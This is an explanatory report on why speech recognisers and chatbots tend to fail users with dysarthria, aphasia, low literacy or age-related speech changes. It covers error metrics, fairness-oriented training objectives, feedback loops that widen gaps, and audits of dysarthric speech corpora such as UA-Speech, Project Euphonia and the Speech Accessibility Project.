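# Why AI systems often fail worst for the users with the greatest need

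## The users, the systems and how errors are counted

People now commonly use speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text, and chatbots, which answer written questions, to switch on a light, reach a clinic or understand an official letter. Both systems learn from large collections of examples. Nearly all the speech in those collections is typical speech, meaning speech without a disorder, and most of the writing comes from people who write with ease. Users whose speech or writing differs from these examples tend to get worse results, and some of them need the systems most because they have few other ways to do these tasks.

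*Making Speech-Based Assistive Technology Work for a Real User* (Li, Fredette and colleagues, 2013) describes a middle-aged man living at The Boston Home, a residence for adults with multiple sclerosis and similar diseases. He had a good memory, minimal control of his arms and no movement in his legs, and he wanted to email friends and family without a carer in the room. He could not work a keyboard, and a head mouse, which moves the pointer as the user's head moves, caused fatigue, double vision and facial pain. His remaining option was speech, but his voice was strained and short of breath, and its pitch wavered within a single utterance. The team trained commercial dictation software on his speech and adjusted it as well as they could, but it was still too unreliable for him to use a desktop computer effectively.

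He drove his wheelchair with switches in his headrest and dialled the phone with a breath-activated switch, but voice was the only way left for him to use the computer. The team eventually succeeded by changing the task. Their email program responded to about 45 fixed phrases and sent his messages as sound recordings, without transcripts. Over the next 16 months he sent 210 emails, having never before sent one without help. His speech was no clearer than before, so at least part of the original failure was due to the design.

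Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2013, but they still fail some of the users who need them most. In *Freedom of speech*, Bates (2026) writes that she has cerebral palsy and types with one hand, one key at a time. Before she found a tool that adapted to her voice, she spent "endless hours" with other recognition software and got almost nothing that made sense.

### Four groups of users

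**Dysarthria and other atypical speech.** Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled speech muscles. Speakers know the words they want to say but cannot form them clearly. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's clinical guide *Dysarthria in Adults* lists audible signs that include short phrases, low volume, imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, a nasal tone and unusual speed or silences. It reports that dysarthria affects 44 to 88% of people with Parkinson's disease, 22 to 58% of people with an acute stroke and 40 to 51% of people with multiple sclerosis at some point in that disease.

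Estimates of how many people are affected are less certain. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) says that dysarthria affects about 170 people per 100,000. A review, *Silent Speech Interfaces for Speech Restoration* (2020), gives the same number as an incidence, which counts new cases and would imply a different total of people living with the condition. Youth Today's *Unrecognized by Alexa and Siri, impaired speech is being used* (2021) reports that 7.5 million people in the United States have a speech impairment of some kind. This broader category, atypical speech, also includes stuttering and the speech of many deaf people and people with Down syndrome.

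These users depend on voice because the illness that weakens the mouth often weakens the hands too. The same review warns that they may therefore be unable to use communication aids that need physical control. The participant in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a progressive loss of muscle control), had no functional use of his arms or legs. He managed 6.3 correct words a minute with a head mouse and 6.8 by speaking to listeners who had practice in understanding him, but strangers could not understand him at all.

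**Aphasia** is the loss of the ability to produce or understand language after brain damage, most often a stroke. *Treatment of aphasia in linguistically diverse populations* reports that it can affect speaking, listening, reading, writing and even gesture, and gives an estimate of over two million people with aphasia in the US. People with fluent aphasia speak smoothly but use wrong words and have trouble understanding language, while those with nonfluent aphasia speak slowly and in fragments.

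Speech errors tend to be less consistent in aphasia than in dysarthria. *NUVA* (2021), a paper on checking whether patients have named a picture correctly, illustrates this with the word "spoon". A person with dysarthria says "poon", and is likely to get other words beginning with s wrong in the same way. A person with aphasia may make one sort of error in the morning and another in the afternoon. A recogniser can learn a regular distortion from enough recordings, but it has much less to learn from errors that keep changing. Writing may not be an alternative, since a person with aphasia who cannot find a word when speaking may be unable to write it either. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025), on communication aids for people with aphasia, reports from interviews that many stroke survivors also have trouble typing with both hands. The designers concluded that speech input could make such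 aids easier to use, even though the users' speech is impaired.

**Low literacy** means difficulty reading or writing well enough for everyday tasks, in any language the person uses. UNESCO estimates that roughly 750 million adults worldwide lack basic literacy, and many more can read a street sign but struggle with a benefits form. Their speech may be typical, but they tend to spell words by ear, use little punctuation and write short messages without the details a practised writer would include. A chatbot should suit them because it can put an official letter into plain words at any hour, and a voice interface lets them speak instead of writing. But the answer often comes back as text, and a person who reads with difficulty has a harder time noticing errors in it.

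**Old age.** Roughly one person in ten worldwide is 65 or over. Old age is not a disorder, and many people speak at eighty much as they did at fifty, so the relevant group is smaller than the age bracket. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which older adults tended to prefer speaking to typing. According to the same research, speech becomes slower, quieter and hoarser with cognitive impairment, and contains more pauses. The paper cites a forecast of 13.8 million cases of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias in the United States by 2060.

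The four groups overlap heavily. *COS-Speech*, a plan for standardising how researchers measure dysarthria after stroke, reports that 52% of stroke survivors have dysarthria, 41% have aphasia and 28% have both. The estimates in *Communication partner training for student health and social care professionals* range from 7 to 77% for aphasia and from 4 to 29% for both, so 28% is near the top of the second range. Still, a recording labelled "aphasia" may well also contain slurred consonants from dysarthria, and a recogniser's mistakes on it could come from either condition.

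### From sound to text, and from text to an answer

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second, usually 16,000 for speech. Software cuts these measurements into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and calculates how much energy each slice has at low, middle and high frequencies. The result is a kind of picture of the sound, with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

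In recognisers such as Whisper, an openly available family of models from OpenAI that researchers often test, two neural networks take over from there. The encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers that summarise which speech sounds are likely where. The decoder then produces the transcript one piece at a time, a piece being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, using both the encoder's output and the text it has already produced:

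$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{sound})=\prod_{t}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\text{sound})$$

Here $w_t$ is the piece at position $t$. Conditioning on earlier pieces lets the decoder favor likely text. Suppose a speaker with dysarthria asks for a bowl and a "poon". "Spoon" is a far more common continuation, so the decoder can output the intended word. But when most of the sounds in a sentence are unclear, the decoder relies mainly on the preceding text and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke. This error is harder to catch than gibberish because it looks like a good transcript.

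An encoder trained on little dysarthric speech will handle it badly even if the sound contains everything a listener needs, and more recordings should help. If a speaker pronounces two words identically, more recordings won't help, and only context can distinguish them. How well human listeners understand the speaker is a rough way to tell these two problems apart. Strangers find it hard to understand Condado, a computer scientist with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, but his family and his long-time colleague Lobo understand him almost perfectly, so his speech, at least, retains most of the information. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, infer that it has patterns a machine could learn too.

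Voice interfaces also need end-of-speech detection, a rule for deciding when the user has finished, which many recognition tests leave out. A common version waits for a silence of a certain length. Somebody who says "turn on the", pauses to search for the next word, and then says "bedroom light" may find that the device has already acted on the first three words. Cohn and colleagues point to this problem for people with dementia, whom an assistant may interrupt because they speak slowly. The cause is the waiting time, which a designer chose and can change, rather than the encoder or decoder. A test on complete recordings, cut by hand at the right places, will miss this failure.

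The transcript usually goes to a second system that works out what the user wants. Increasingly, this is a language model, a system trained to predict text. (Some newer assistants process sound directly and skip the transcript.) The model first trains on an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next piece, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers when it is wrong. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, and on ratings of which answers are better, until it behaves like a chatbot. The mix of examples at all these stages, called the training distribution, determines which kinds of message the model handles well. Someone who types a question with unusual spelling therefore has a problem similar to the dysarthric speaker's. A question may also leave out the symptom or date that the right answer depends on, and correcting the spelling would not fix that.

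### How researchers count errors

The standard measure for recognisers is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the transcript with a reference, normally a human's record of what the speaker said, and counts the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words substituted, $D$ the number missing from the transcript, $I$ the number added to it, and $N$ the number of words in the reference.

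*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a competition between speech recognisers. The speaker said "how do you spell exercise", which is five words. One system produced "how do you feel exercise", which has one substitution and so a word error rate of $1/5$, or 20%. Another produced "how to spell exercise", which replaces "do" with "to" and omits "you", so its rate is $2/5$, or 40%. The second transcript has twice the error rate, yet anyone reading it would know what the speaker wanted, which is hard to tell from the first.

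A semantic score tries to capture this by measuring how much of the meaning survives, whatever the exact words. Zheng and colleagues had six people read transcripts beside the references and rate how well the meaning came through, then fitted a formula to the ratings:

$$\text{SemScore}=0.40\,L+0.28\,M+0.32\,P$$

$L$ measures whether the transcript preserves the logical content of the reference, $M$ measures how close the two are in meaning, as judged with a language model, and $P$ measures how alike they sound. "How do you feel exercise" scores about 42%, and "how to spell exercise" scores about 90%. The formula predicts how a human reader would judge the transcript, so a simple device that accepts only exact commands could fail on a sentence that scores 90%.

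Zheng and colleagues compared 29 systems and found that the two measures ranked them almost identically, with a correlation of −0.96. Alsayegh and Masood likewise found semantic measures largely redundant with word error rate in aggregate. The exception was a set of badly garbled transcripts that still conveyed part of what the speaker meant. Such transcripts come disproportionately from people with severe dysarthria, so the choice of measure matters most for them.

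Character error rate applies the same formula to letters. If a recogniser writes "poon" for "spoon", the word error rate for that word is 100% and the character error rate 20%. Condado and Lobo ran Whisper's large-v3 model, before any adaptation, on 100 of Condado's utterances and got a word error rate of 30% and a character error rate of 16%. The gap suggests that many of the wrong words were close to the right ones, so a patient reader could often work out what was meant. This isn't guaranteed, because a small spelling error can reverse the meaning, as when "can't" becomes "can".

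Word error rate can also exceed 100%. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) reports a rate of 128.4% for unadapted Whisper on the speech of one German man with dysarthria.

 

Substitutions and deletions together can never exceed the number of words spoken, so the excess must come from at least 28 added words for every 100 in the reference. Some may be long German words that the system broke into pieces, and others are probably invented text. Zheng and colleagues capped the rate at 100% for each utterance, so a transcript with a paragraph of invented text scores no worse than a blank one. They also scored each transcript against whichever of two references suited it better, one with the speaker's hesitations and one without. Because scoring rules differ, error rates from different studies are only loosely comparable, even when the recogniser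 is the same.

### Two meanings of "failing worst"

All these measures describe how often a system goes wrong, but not what happens to the user after an error. If $p$ is the chance of an error on one attempt and $c$ is the average loss from an error in time, money or harm, the expected loss per attempt is $p \times c$. A group can be worse off because $p$ is higher, $c$ is higher, or both.

Typing speeds suggest how much $c$ can vary. KPR's *Evidence on computer text entry by people with disabilities* pools 39 studies with 248 participants. People averaged 12.5 words a minute on a standard keyboard, 4.2 on an on-screen keyboard with a pointer, and 1.7 with scanning, where a highlight moves over the letters and the user presses a switch at the right one. If a recogniser ruins a ten-word sentence, the word error rate is the same however the user types, but retyping the sentence takes 48 seconds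 on the standard keyboard and nearly six minutes by scanning.

The harm an error causes also depends on the purpose of the call or command. *It became an endless loop. I had to hang up* describes Loranger, who has a severe stammer, asthma and a history of three heart attacks, and relies on the phone for his health. An automated phone system that cannot process his speech is only a nuisance when he calls a shop, but it puts him in danger when he is calling about his heart. Cohn and colleagues also cite research in which people who met errors early on were less likely to use a system, even after it improved. People who give up drop out of the usage records, so the system looks better than it is.

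But great need and poor recognition do not always go together. *Colin Hughes, tech accessibility advocate* describes a man who cannot use his arms because of muscular dystrophy and runs his television, heating and blinds through Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. He depends on it completely, and it works for him. In *AdaptType* (2026), a study of text entry in virtual reality for people with upper-body motor impairments, voice did best overall, but one participant with a voice impairment found it more laborious than any participant found any other method. Conversely, a person with severe dysarthria who can use their hands well can type, and so loses little when speech recognition fails.

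So the claim requires both conditions to hold for the same people. Its testable form is that, on the same system and the same task, users in these groups get more errors than typical speakers and practised writers do, and each error harms them more because they have fewer ways around it. Equal error rates on comparable speech or questions would refute the first half. The second half would fail if the people with the highest error rates mostly had a quick alternative, or if their errors were no harder to correct than anyone else's.

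## Why training for the average user leaves rare users behind

Training needs a number to reduce, and the usual choice is the average error over all the training examples. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average error for a population as a sum over groups:

$$R=\sum_g \gamma_g R_g$$

$R_g$ is the average error for group $g$, and $\gamma_g$ is that group's share of the population. When a developer trains on a fixed collection of recordings, the group's share of the collection replaces $\gamma_g$. Speakers who supply 1% of the recordings therefore get 1% of the weight, however badly the system works for them.

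End-of-speech detection gives a simple example, with invented numbers. Suppose a device can wait for a short or a long silence before it acts. The short wait fails on 1% of commands from typical speakers and 50% of commands from atypical speakers, because it cuts them off in mid-sentence. The long wait fails on 10% of atypical speakers' commands. It also fails on 4.5% of typical speakers' commands, since people think the device hasn't heard them and start again. The average error then depends on who is in the data:

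| Atypical speakers' share of the data | Average error, short wait | Average error, long wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.49% | 4.56% |
| 8% | 4.92% | 4.94% |
| 10% | 5.90% | 5.05% |

Training results in the short wait unless atypical speakers make up more than about 8% of the data. A designer who sets the wait by hand to minimize total failures will choose the same wait.

At a 1% share, switching to the long wait would prevent 40 failures for atypical speakers in every 10,000 commands and cause about 347 more for typical speakers. The average counts these failures equally, but whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm each one does. The long wait would be better if a failure did about nine times as much harm to an atypical speaker as to a typical one. That ratio is not absurd, since by the typing speeds in the previous section, correcting a ruined sentence takes about seven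 times as long by scanning as on a standard keyboard.

The average error in the training data can also differ from the average among actual users. If atypical speakers make up 10% of the users but 1% of the recordings, training picks the short wait even though the long one would cause fewer failures among the actual users. A standard correction is to multiply each recording's error by its group's share of users divided by the group's share of recordings, which is 10 for atypical speakers in this example. Rolf and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unstable when this ratio is large, because a handful of recordings then strongly influences it.

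### Why each atypical recording teaches less

So far the example has assumed that the system learns each group's needs equally well and merely weighs them differently. With few recordings it may not learn them at all. Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\, n^{-q}+\delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group and $n$ is the number from everybody. The first term covers what the system can learn only from the group itself, such as how its members distort consonants. The second covers what it can learn from anyone, such as which words tend to follow each other. The last, $\delta_g$, is a floor that more data of the same kind will not lower. When $\sigma_g$ is large, a million more recordings of typical speech do little for the group.

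Variety within a group should make $\sigma_g$ large. One speaker with dysarthria may drop the first consonant of a word, another may speak through the nose, and a third may run out of breath after three words. Two speakers with dysarthria can differ more than two typical speakers do, so a recording of one is a poorer guide to how the other will sound.

The exponent $p$ sets how fast the first term shrinks. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, none of them speech. For simple photographs, $p$ was about 0.5, so halving the term takes about four times as many examples from the group. For photographs of skin lesions from patients aged 55 and over, $p$ was 0.2, so halving the term takes 32 times as many. These estimates were unstable, and Rolf and colleagues caution against reading much into the exact values.

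Because a model learns the most from a group's first few examples, the formula also implies that even a developer who cares only about the average should give small groups a larger share of the recordings than their share of users. If two groups are equally hard to learn and $p$ is 0.5, a group with 1% of the users should get about 4.5% of the recordings. If $\sigma_g^2$ is four times as large for the small group, its share should be about 10%. This calculation treats all recordings as costing the same, but recordings of people who tire quickly when they speak probably cost more. Still, a collection with almost no atypical speech is hard to defend as efficient.

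Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Canada, bases a broader argument about outliers on the variety of people's needs. In the talk *We Count*, Treviranus describes a plot of these needs as a "starburst", with 80% of them crowded into the middle fifth of the space and the other 20% scattered across the rest. An essay from the Centre adds that the outer points lie further and further apart, so any one measure may help only a small minority, "potentially a minority of one". On this view, disabled people have only their distance from the middle in common, so a developer can't represent them by adding a second cluster to the data, and may delete them as noise when cleaning it.

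Treviranus came to this argument in 2015, while testing models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. The test scenario involved a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards, and every model would have driven on and hit her. The developers asked Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs. The later models produced the same result "with greater confidence", because the new data showed wheelchairs moving forwards.

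This is an anecdote without published figures, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to speech recognition too. Training a recogniser on a thousand recordings of mild dysarthria could leave it no more accurate on severe cases, and more confident in its mistakes. Treviranus goes too far in University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, which holds that any statistical finding is wrong for people far from the average. A model that minimises average error can still give different people different answers, because its output depends on the input. The 80% and 20% figures are also rough. According to This is HCD's *The Human Starburst*, they come from a question Treviranus has informally asked people since 1979.

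### How the gap can grow

Some systems keep learning from the people who use them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show how this can turn a small gap into a large one, a process they call disparity amplification. Users who get poor results leave, the next version learns from fewer people like them, its errors on them rise, and more of them leave. Their general rule for the number of users in group $k$ is

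$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users in round $t$, $b_k$ is the number of newcomers each round, and $\nu(R_k)$ is the fraction who stay when the group's error is $R_k$. In the simplest version $\nu(R_k)=1-R_k$, so if the error rate is 20%, 20% of the group leaves.

A simulation tested this with two groups of users, each represented by a cloud of points on a plane. The system had to draw one straight line separating two classes of point. A horizontal line worked well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone was no better than random guessing for the other. Each group began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more every round. At first the system was accurate for both. Then chance errors left one group slightly smaller, the next line tilted slightly towards the larger group, and the smaller group lost more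 users. On most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and after 500 that group supplied almost none of the data. The groups had started with equal numbers and equal error rates, so neither an initial shortage of data nor a harder task caused the gap.

The same rule, applied to the invented timeouts, shows that retraining can preserve whichever wait the system starts with, including a bad one. A group's size is stable when departures equal arrivals, which happens at $b_k/R_k$ users. Suppose 1,000 typical and 1,000 atypical speakers arrive each round. With the short wait, the groups settle at 100,000 typical and 2,000 atypical speakers. Atypical speakers are then just under 2% of the data, despite being half of all arrivals. That is well below the 8% threshold, so retraining keeps the short wait. With the long wait, the groups settle at about 22,000 and 10,000.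 Atypical speakers are then 31% of the data, so retraining keeps the long wait.

Meanwhile the developer's figures may keep improving. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that as a group shrinks, it contributes less to the overall error, so the average can improve while the group's service gets worse. If atypical speakers fall from 8% to 1% of the users of the short wait, the average error drops from 4.92% to 1.49%, even though nobody has received better service.

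It is much less certain how often this happens in real products. Hashimoto and colleagues paid 1,000 participants to copy ten tweets each using an autocomplete system. Some participants copied tweets in African-American English and others in Standard-American English, and all then reported whether they would keep using the system. But the researchers simulated the rounds of leaving and retraining from these answers, and the participants did not necessarily write either dialect themselves.

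The retention rule is doubtful for the users in this report for another reason. A person who can't reach the light switch may put up with a voice assistant that fails half the time, which a person who can reach it would soon abandon. Recordings from those who stay would remain in the data and weaken the loop, but the device would keep failing the people who most need it. Some people with atypical speech, however, do give up on voice systems altogether. A recogniser trained once on a fixed collection of recordings has no such loop, though it can keep whatever gap it started with.

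### Training for the worst-served group

The remedy that Hashimoto and colleagues propose is to minimise the highest group error instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g R_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for everything the system can adjust. In the timeout example the highest group error is 50% with the short wait and 10% with the long one, so this rule picks the long wait however rare atypical speakers are. Hashimoto and colleagues compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement does the most for the worst-off, and accept that it inherits the objections to Rawls. One is that it is extremely averse to risk: it would accept any number of extra failures for typical speakers to prevent a few in the worst-served group. An alternative is to keep adding everyone's losses together but give more weight to losses that fall on people who are already badly off.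 The ninefold weight in the timeout example is a version of that.

A developer often doesn't know which group each user belongs to. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore train only on examples whose error is above a threshold, giving more weight to those with larger errors. They only have to guess how small the smallest group might be. In the two-cluster simulation, this kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%. In the autocomplete test, it raised median satisfaction among people copying African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion willing to continue from 0.70 to 0.85. There was a slight loss for the other group.

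In speech recognition, the method cannot distinguish recordings with wrong transcripts from recordings of speakers whose speech the system has not yet learned to transcribe, because both produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found a related problem when they trained speech recognisers on sets of six languages and treated each language as a group. Ordinary worst-group training made results for the worst language worse in 7 of 14 settings and raised the average error in all 14. The training error grows with the length of a recording and includes a part that no training can remove. The method therefore gave extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings but was already among the languages the system handled best. A single language could receive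 nearly all the weight for long stretches of training.

They compared languages on batches of roughly equal total duration and slowed the growth of any weight that was already large. Results for the worst-performing language then improved in all 14 settings, and the average improved in 13. The biggest gain was for Cantonese, where the character error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, a relative reduction of 47.1%.

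These results for languages may not carry over to speech disorders, and each language here had at least an hour of training data. But slow dysarthric speech also produces long recordings, and some errors in recognizing it may be impossible to fix, so the uncorrected method could easily focus training on the recordings it can improve least.

Treviranus's centre has tried a cruder approach that it calls the "lawnmower of justice". It cuts off the top of the bell curve to remove the advantage of being like everyone else, so that the model has to take account of people at the edges. Treviranus describes it as a very early model. In the timeout example, the developer would have to discard about 88% of the typical recordings before training produced the long wait. Discarding them does little harm when training only sets a timeout, but a speech recogniser would also lose much of the information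 about words and grammar that typical speech provides.

### The inverse care law

This arithmetic predicts poor service for anyone who is rare in the data, whatever their need, including people with an unusual accent who can type perfectly well. An older argument from medicine connects poor service directly to need. In *The Inverse Care Law*, Julian Tudor Hart (1971), a family doctor in a Welsh mining village, wrote that "the availability of good medical care tends to vary inversely with the need". In the areas with the most sickness and death, family doctors had more patients and less hospital support, and hospital staff worked in older buildings with less equipment.

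Tudor Hart blamed the market for the inverse care law, arguing that the law operated most completely where medicine was most exposed to market forces. Doctors with a choice of post went to prosperous areas, which already had good premises and colleagues, and this attracted still more staff and equipment. Even within a public health service, the proportion of people in England and Wales living in areas short of doctors rose from 17% to 34% between 1961 and 1967. Disparity amplification closely resembles this process, since the better-served group again attracts what it needs to improve further. The causes differ, because doctors choose where to work, whereas a recogniser can fail a user because its training adds up errors over all recordings, without anyone intending the result to be unfair.

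*The inverse care law re-examined* (Cookson, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found that the law in its original form persists in almost all low-income and middle-income countries. In high-income countries, the paper describes a "disproportionate care law", in which disadvantaged people receive more care, but the care is of worse quality and not enough for their additional needs. Voice interfaces are more like this second pattern, because the same assistant is on sale to everyone but may not work as well for a person with dysarthria.

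If the market is the main cause, performance gaps should be widest for groups that developers expect to earn little from, and should narrow when somebody else pays for the recordings. If rarity alone is enough to cause them, a wealthy speaker with a rare disorder will get poor results too.

### What more data can and cannot fix

In the timeout example, the developer has to choose between the groups because everyone gets the same wait. A more flexible system could use the words and the speaker's pace to decide how long to wait. "Turn on the" is plainly unfinished, so the system could wait longer after it and act quickly after "turn on the light". Suppose this system kept failures at 1% for typical speakers and 10% for atypical ones. The average would be 1.09%, lower than with either fixed wait, so ordinary training to minimize average error would select it. But that is only 0.4 percentage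 points better than the short wait, and a developer who watches the average may not think it worth much work.

A large model with enough varied data may therefore serve both groups without a trade-off. The results from Bartelds and colleagues suggest this, since average performance usually improved along with performance on the worst language. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) found similar evidence in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* when they predicted people's incomes from census data. Training a separate model for each group raised both groups' errors, because neither model could learn from the other group's examples.

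Chen and colleagues also offer a way to sort the causes of a gap. They split the expected error for group $a$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a$$

The noise, $N_a$, is the error that would remain for the best possible predictor using the same inputs. The bias, $B_a$, comes from a model or training objective that doesn't suit the group. In this technical sense, using a single wait time for everyone is biased against slow speakers. The variance, $V_a$, comes from which examples happened to be in the training set, and is high when there are few examples or they differ a lot. More recordings mainly reduce the variance, and a better design reduces the bias. If the noise differs between groups, a model can have equal error rates for them only if it gets more information or works less well for someone than it could.

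The income predictions contained both kinds of gap. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between men and women in how often the model missed a high earner shrank by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, a difference of about 4 percentage points would remain, along with a difference of about 8 points in how often the model wrongly predicted a high income.

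Words that a speaker pronounces identically add to the noise in speech recognition, meaning the error that no model can remove using the audio alone. A camera on the speaker's lips or a follow-up question could sometimes resolve the ambiguity, just as a chatbot can ask for a missing date.

Researchers can rarely measure this floor. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains that noise and bias are defined by comparison with the best possible classifier, which is usually unavailable. A curve of error against training data doesn't reveal the floor either, because it may flatten when information is missing or when the model is too rigid to use it. Comparison with human listeners is conclusive only when the listeners succeed, since their failure could mean that the information is lost or that they lack practice with that voice.

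The explanations differ in what they lead one to expect when something changes:

| Main cause of the gap | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too few or too similar recordings | Errors fall as varied recordings from the group are added, with little or no harm to typical speakers. People unlike those in the new recordings gain least. |
| One design or objective for everyone | Errors fall when a designer changes a setting or the weights, without new recordings. Typical speakers may lose unless the system can adapt to each user. |
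| Information missing from the sound or the question | Errors level off above those of typical users however much similar data is added. Context, video or a follow-up question helps. |
| Users leaving | The gap widens from one version to the next in systems that learn from their users, as the group's share of the data falls. |

Comparing error rates alone cannot separate these causes. People with severe dysarthria are likely to be rare in the data, to differ greatly from one another and to lose more of the distinctions between sounds, so a rise in errors with severity fits the first three rows equally well. Studies give better evidence when they change one thing, by adding recordings, changing the design or supplying missing information, and keep the rest the same.

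## What audits of the training data show is missing

For years, very few people made recordings of dysarthric speech. From 2008 to 2023, UA-Speech was the largest public English corpus (a collection of recordings with transcripts) for training and testing recognisers on such speech. According to *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), it contains 22 hours of single words read by 16 speakers with cerebral palsy. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, about 31,000 times as much.

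The other standard corpora were also tiny. Nemours has 74 sentences from each of ten men. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues count seven dysarthric speakers in TORGO, while *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of dysarthric speech in many languages, lists eight.

The comparison with Whisper is a little unfair. OpenAI has not released Whisper's training recordings, so outsiders can't count the dysarthric speakers in them, and audio on that scale almost certainly includes some. A better comparison is LibriSpeech, a public corpus that researchers have used since 2015, which contains 960 hours of audiobook readings from 1,100 speakers.

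A lot of atypical speech had also been recorded but not made public. Google started collecting it in 2019 through Project Euphonia. *Disordered Speech Data Collection* (MacDonald, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the collection passed a million phrases in 2021. By August of that year, it had over 60 times as many hours of speech as UA-Speech, according to *Personalized ASR Models from a Large and Diverse Disordered Speech Dataset* (Tomanek and MacDonald, 2021). *Project Euphonia* (Martin, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent total of 1.5 million phrases from about 3,000 people. Only Google's researchers can use the recordings, because the original consent form did not cover sharing.

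The Speech Accessibility Project began recording in April 2023 to build a corpus that others could use. The University of Illinois runs it with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. About 65 organisations now use the data, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project* page.

| Corpus | Speakers | Hours | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-Speech | 16 | 22 | Researchers, for non-commercial work |
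| Project Euphonia, August 2021 | 1,330 | 1,400 | Google |
| Speech Accessibility Project, April 2024 release | 524 | about 415 | Anyone with an approved proposal and a signed agreement, including companies |
| Speech Accessibility Project, current release | about 1,130 | 1,090 | The same |
| LibriSpeech (typical speech) | 1,100 | 960 | Anyone |

The current release is therefore slightly larger than LibriSpeech, and more data is coming, since about 2,000 people had sent in recordings by the end of September 2025. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 959 speakers.

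These counts show that the recordings were absent, but not that their absence caused the errors. The word error rate on UA-Speech's standard test fell from 69.2% in the first published result to 17.8% in the best result by 2023, although the corpus had not grown. Better methods, probably helped by models that had already learned from typical speech, must account for much of that improvement. The best error rates on typical speech fell faster over the same years, by a factor of five. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the growth of typical speech corpora while the dysarthric ones stayed the same size. That is plausible, but comparing results from different tests can't show how much of the difference comes from a shortage of recordings and how much from dysarthric speech being harder to recognise.

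### Who is missing from the new collections

Until November 2023 the Speech Accessibility Project recruited only people with Parkinson's disease. Zheng and colleagues report that people with Parkinson's supplied 73.4% of the training speech in the project's first competition. Parkinson's typically makes speech quiet, flat and breathy, so a recogniser trained on this set would learn from much less of the slurred or strained speech common in other conditions.

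The balance has since improved. In Muller and colleagues' version, 420 of the 1,236 speakers have Parkinson's, 311 have ALS, 240 have cerebral palsy and 165 have Down syndrome. Speech Accessibility Project Challenge 2, the 2026 competition, describes its corpus as balanced across conditions. But only 97 of those 1,236 speakers had had a stroke, about a third as many as had ALS, although stroke is far more common. The clinician-rated recordings that Moure and colleagues used included no stroke survivors.

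This matters for aphasia too, because stroke is its usual cause. The best-known shared collection of aphasic speech is AphasiaBank, which includes Spanish and French as well as English. It belongs to TalkBank, which Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues cite as an example of a group of corpora whose licences forbid commercial use, so a company can't simply train a product on it.

Severe cases are scarce as well. Speech therapists rated 5,342 recordings in the Speech Accessibility Project's first release, all from people with Parkinson's. They judged 76% to be within normal limits for intelligibility, 14% mildly impaired, 8% moderately impaired and 1.5% (about 80 recordings) severely impaired.

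The other 76% were still atypical speech. Only 6% of the recordings sounded fully natural to the therapists, and more than half were moderately monotonous. But training a recogniser on flat, breathy sentences that a stranger can follow does little to help it recognise sentences that a stranger can't. The skew also extends beyond Parkinson's. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (Jia, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that intelligibility ratings bunched at the mildest level in the later release that covers all five conditions.

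Nobody can currently count the severely affected speakers across all corpora. Muller and colleagues found severity ratings for only 611 of 2,057 dysarthric speakers. Some ratings measure how much a listener understands, some measure voice quality, and others record the speaker's own assessment. There is no validated way to convert one kind of rating into another.

Reading ability also affected who was included, though less obviously. All 253 people in the first release and its test set could read prompts from a screen, and all read sentences written for tenth graders (aged about 15 or 16). The project had prepared simpler sentences and a synthetic voice that people could repeat after, but none of these participants used them. People with both dysarthria and low literacy were therefore almost certainly missing. Project Euphonia also added shorter phrases at a third- to fifth-grade level.

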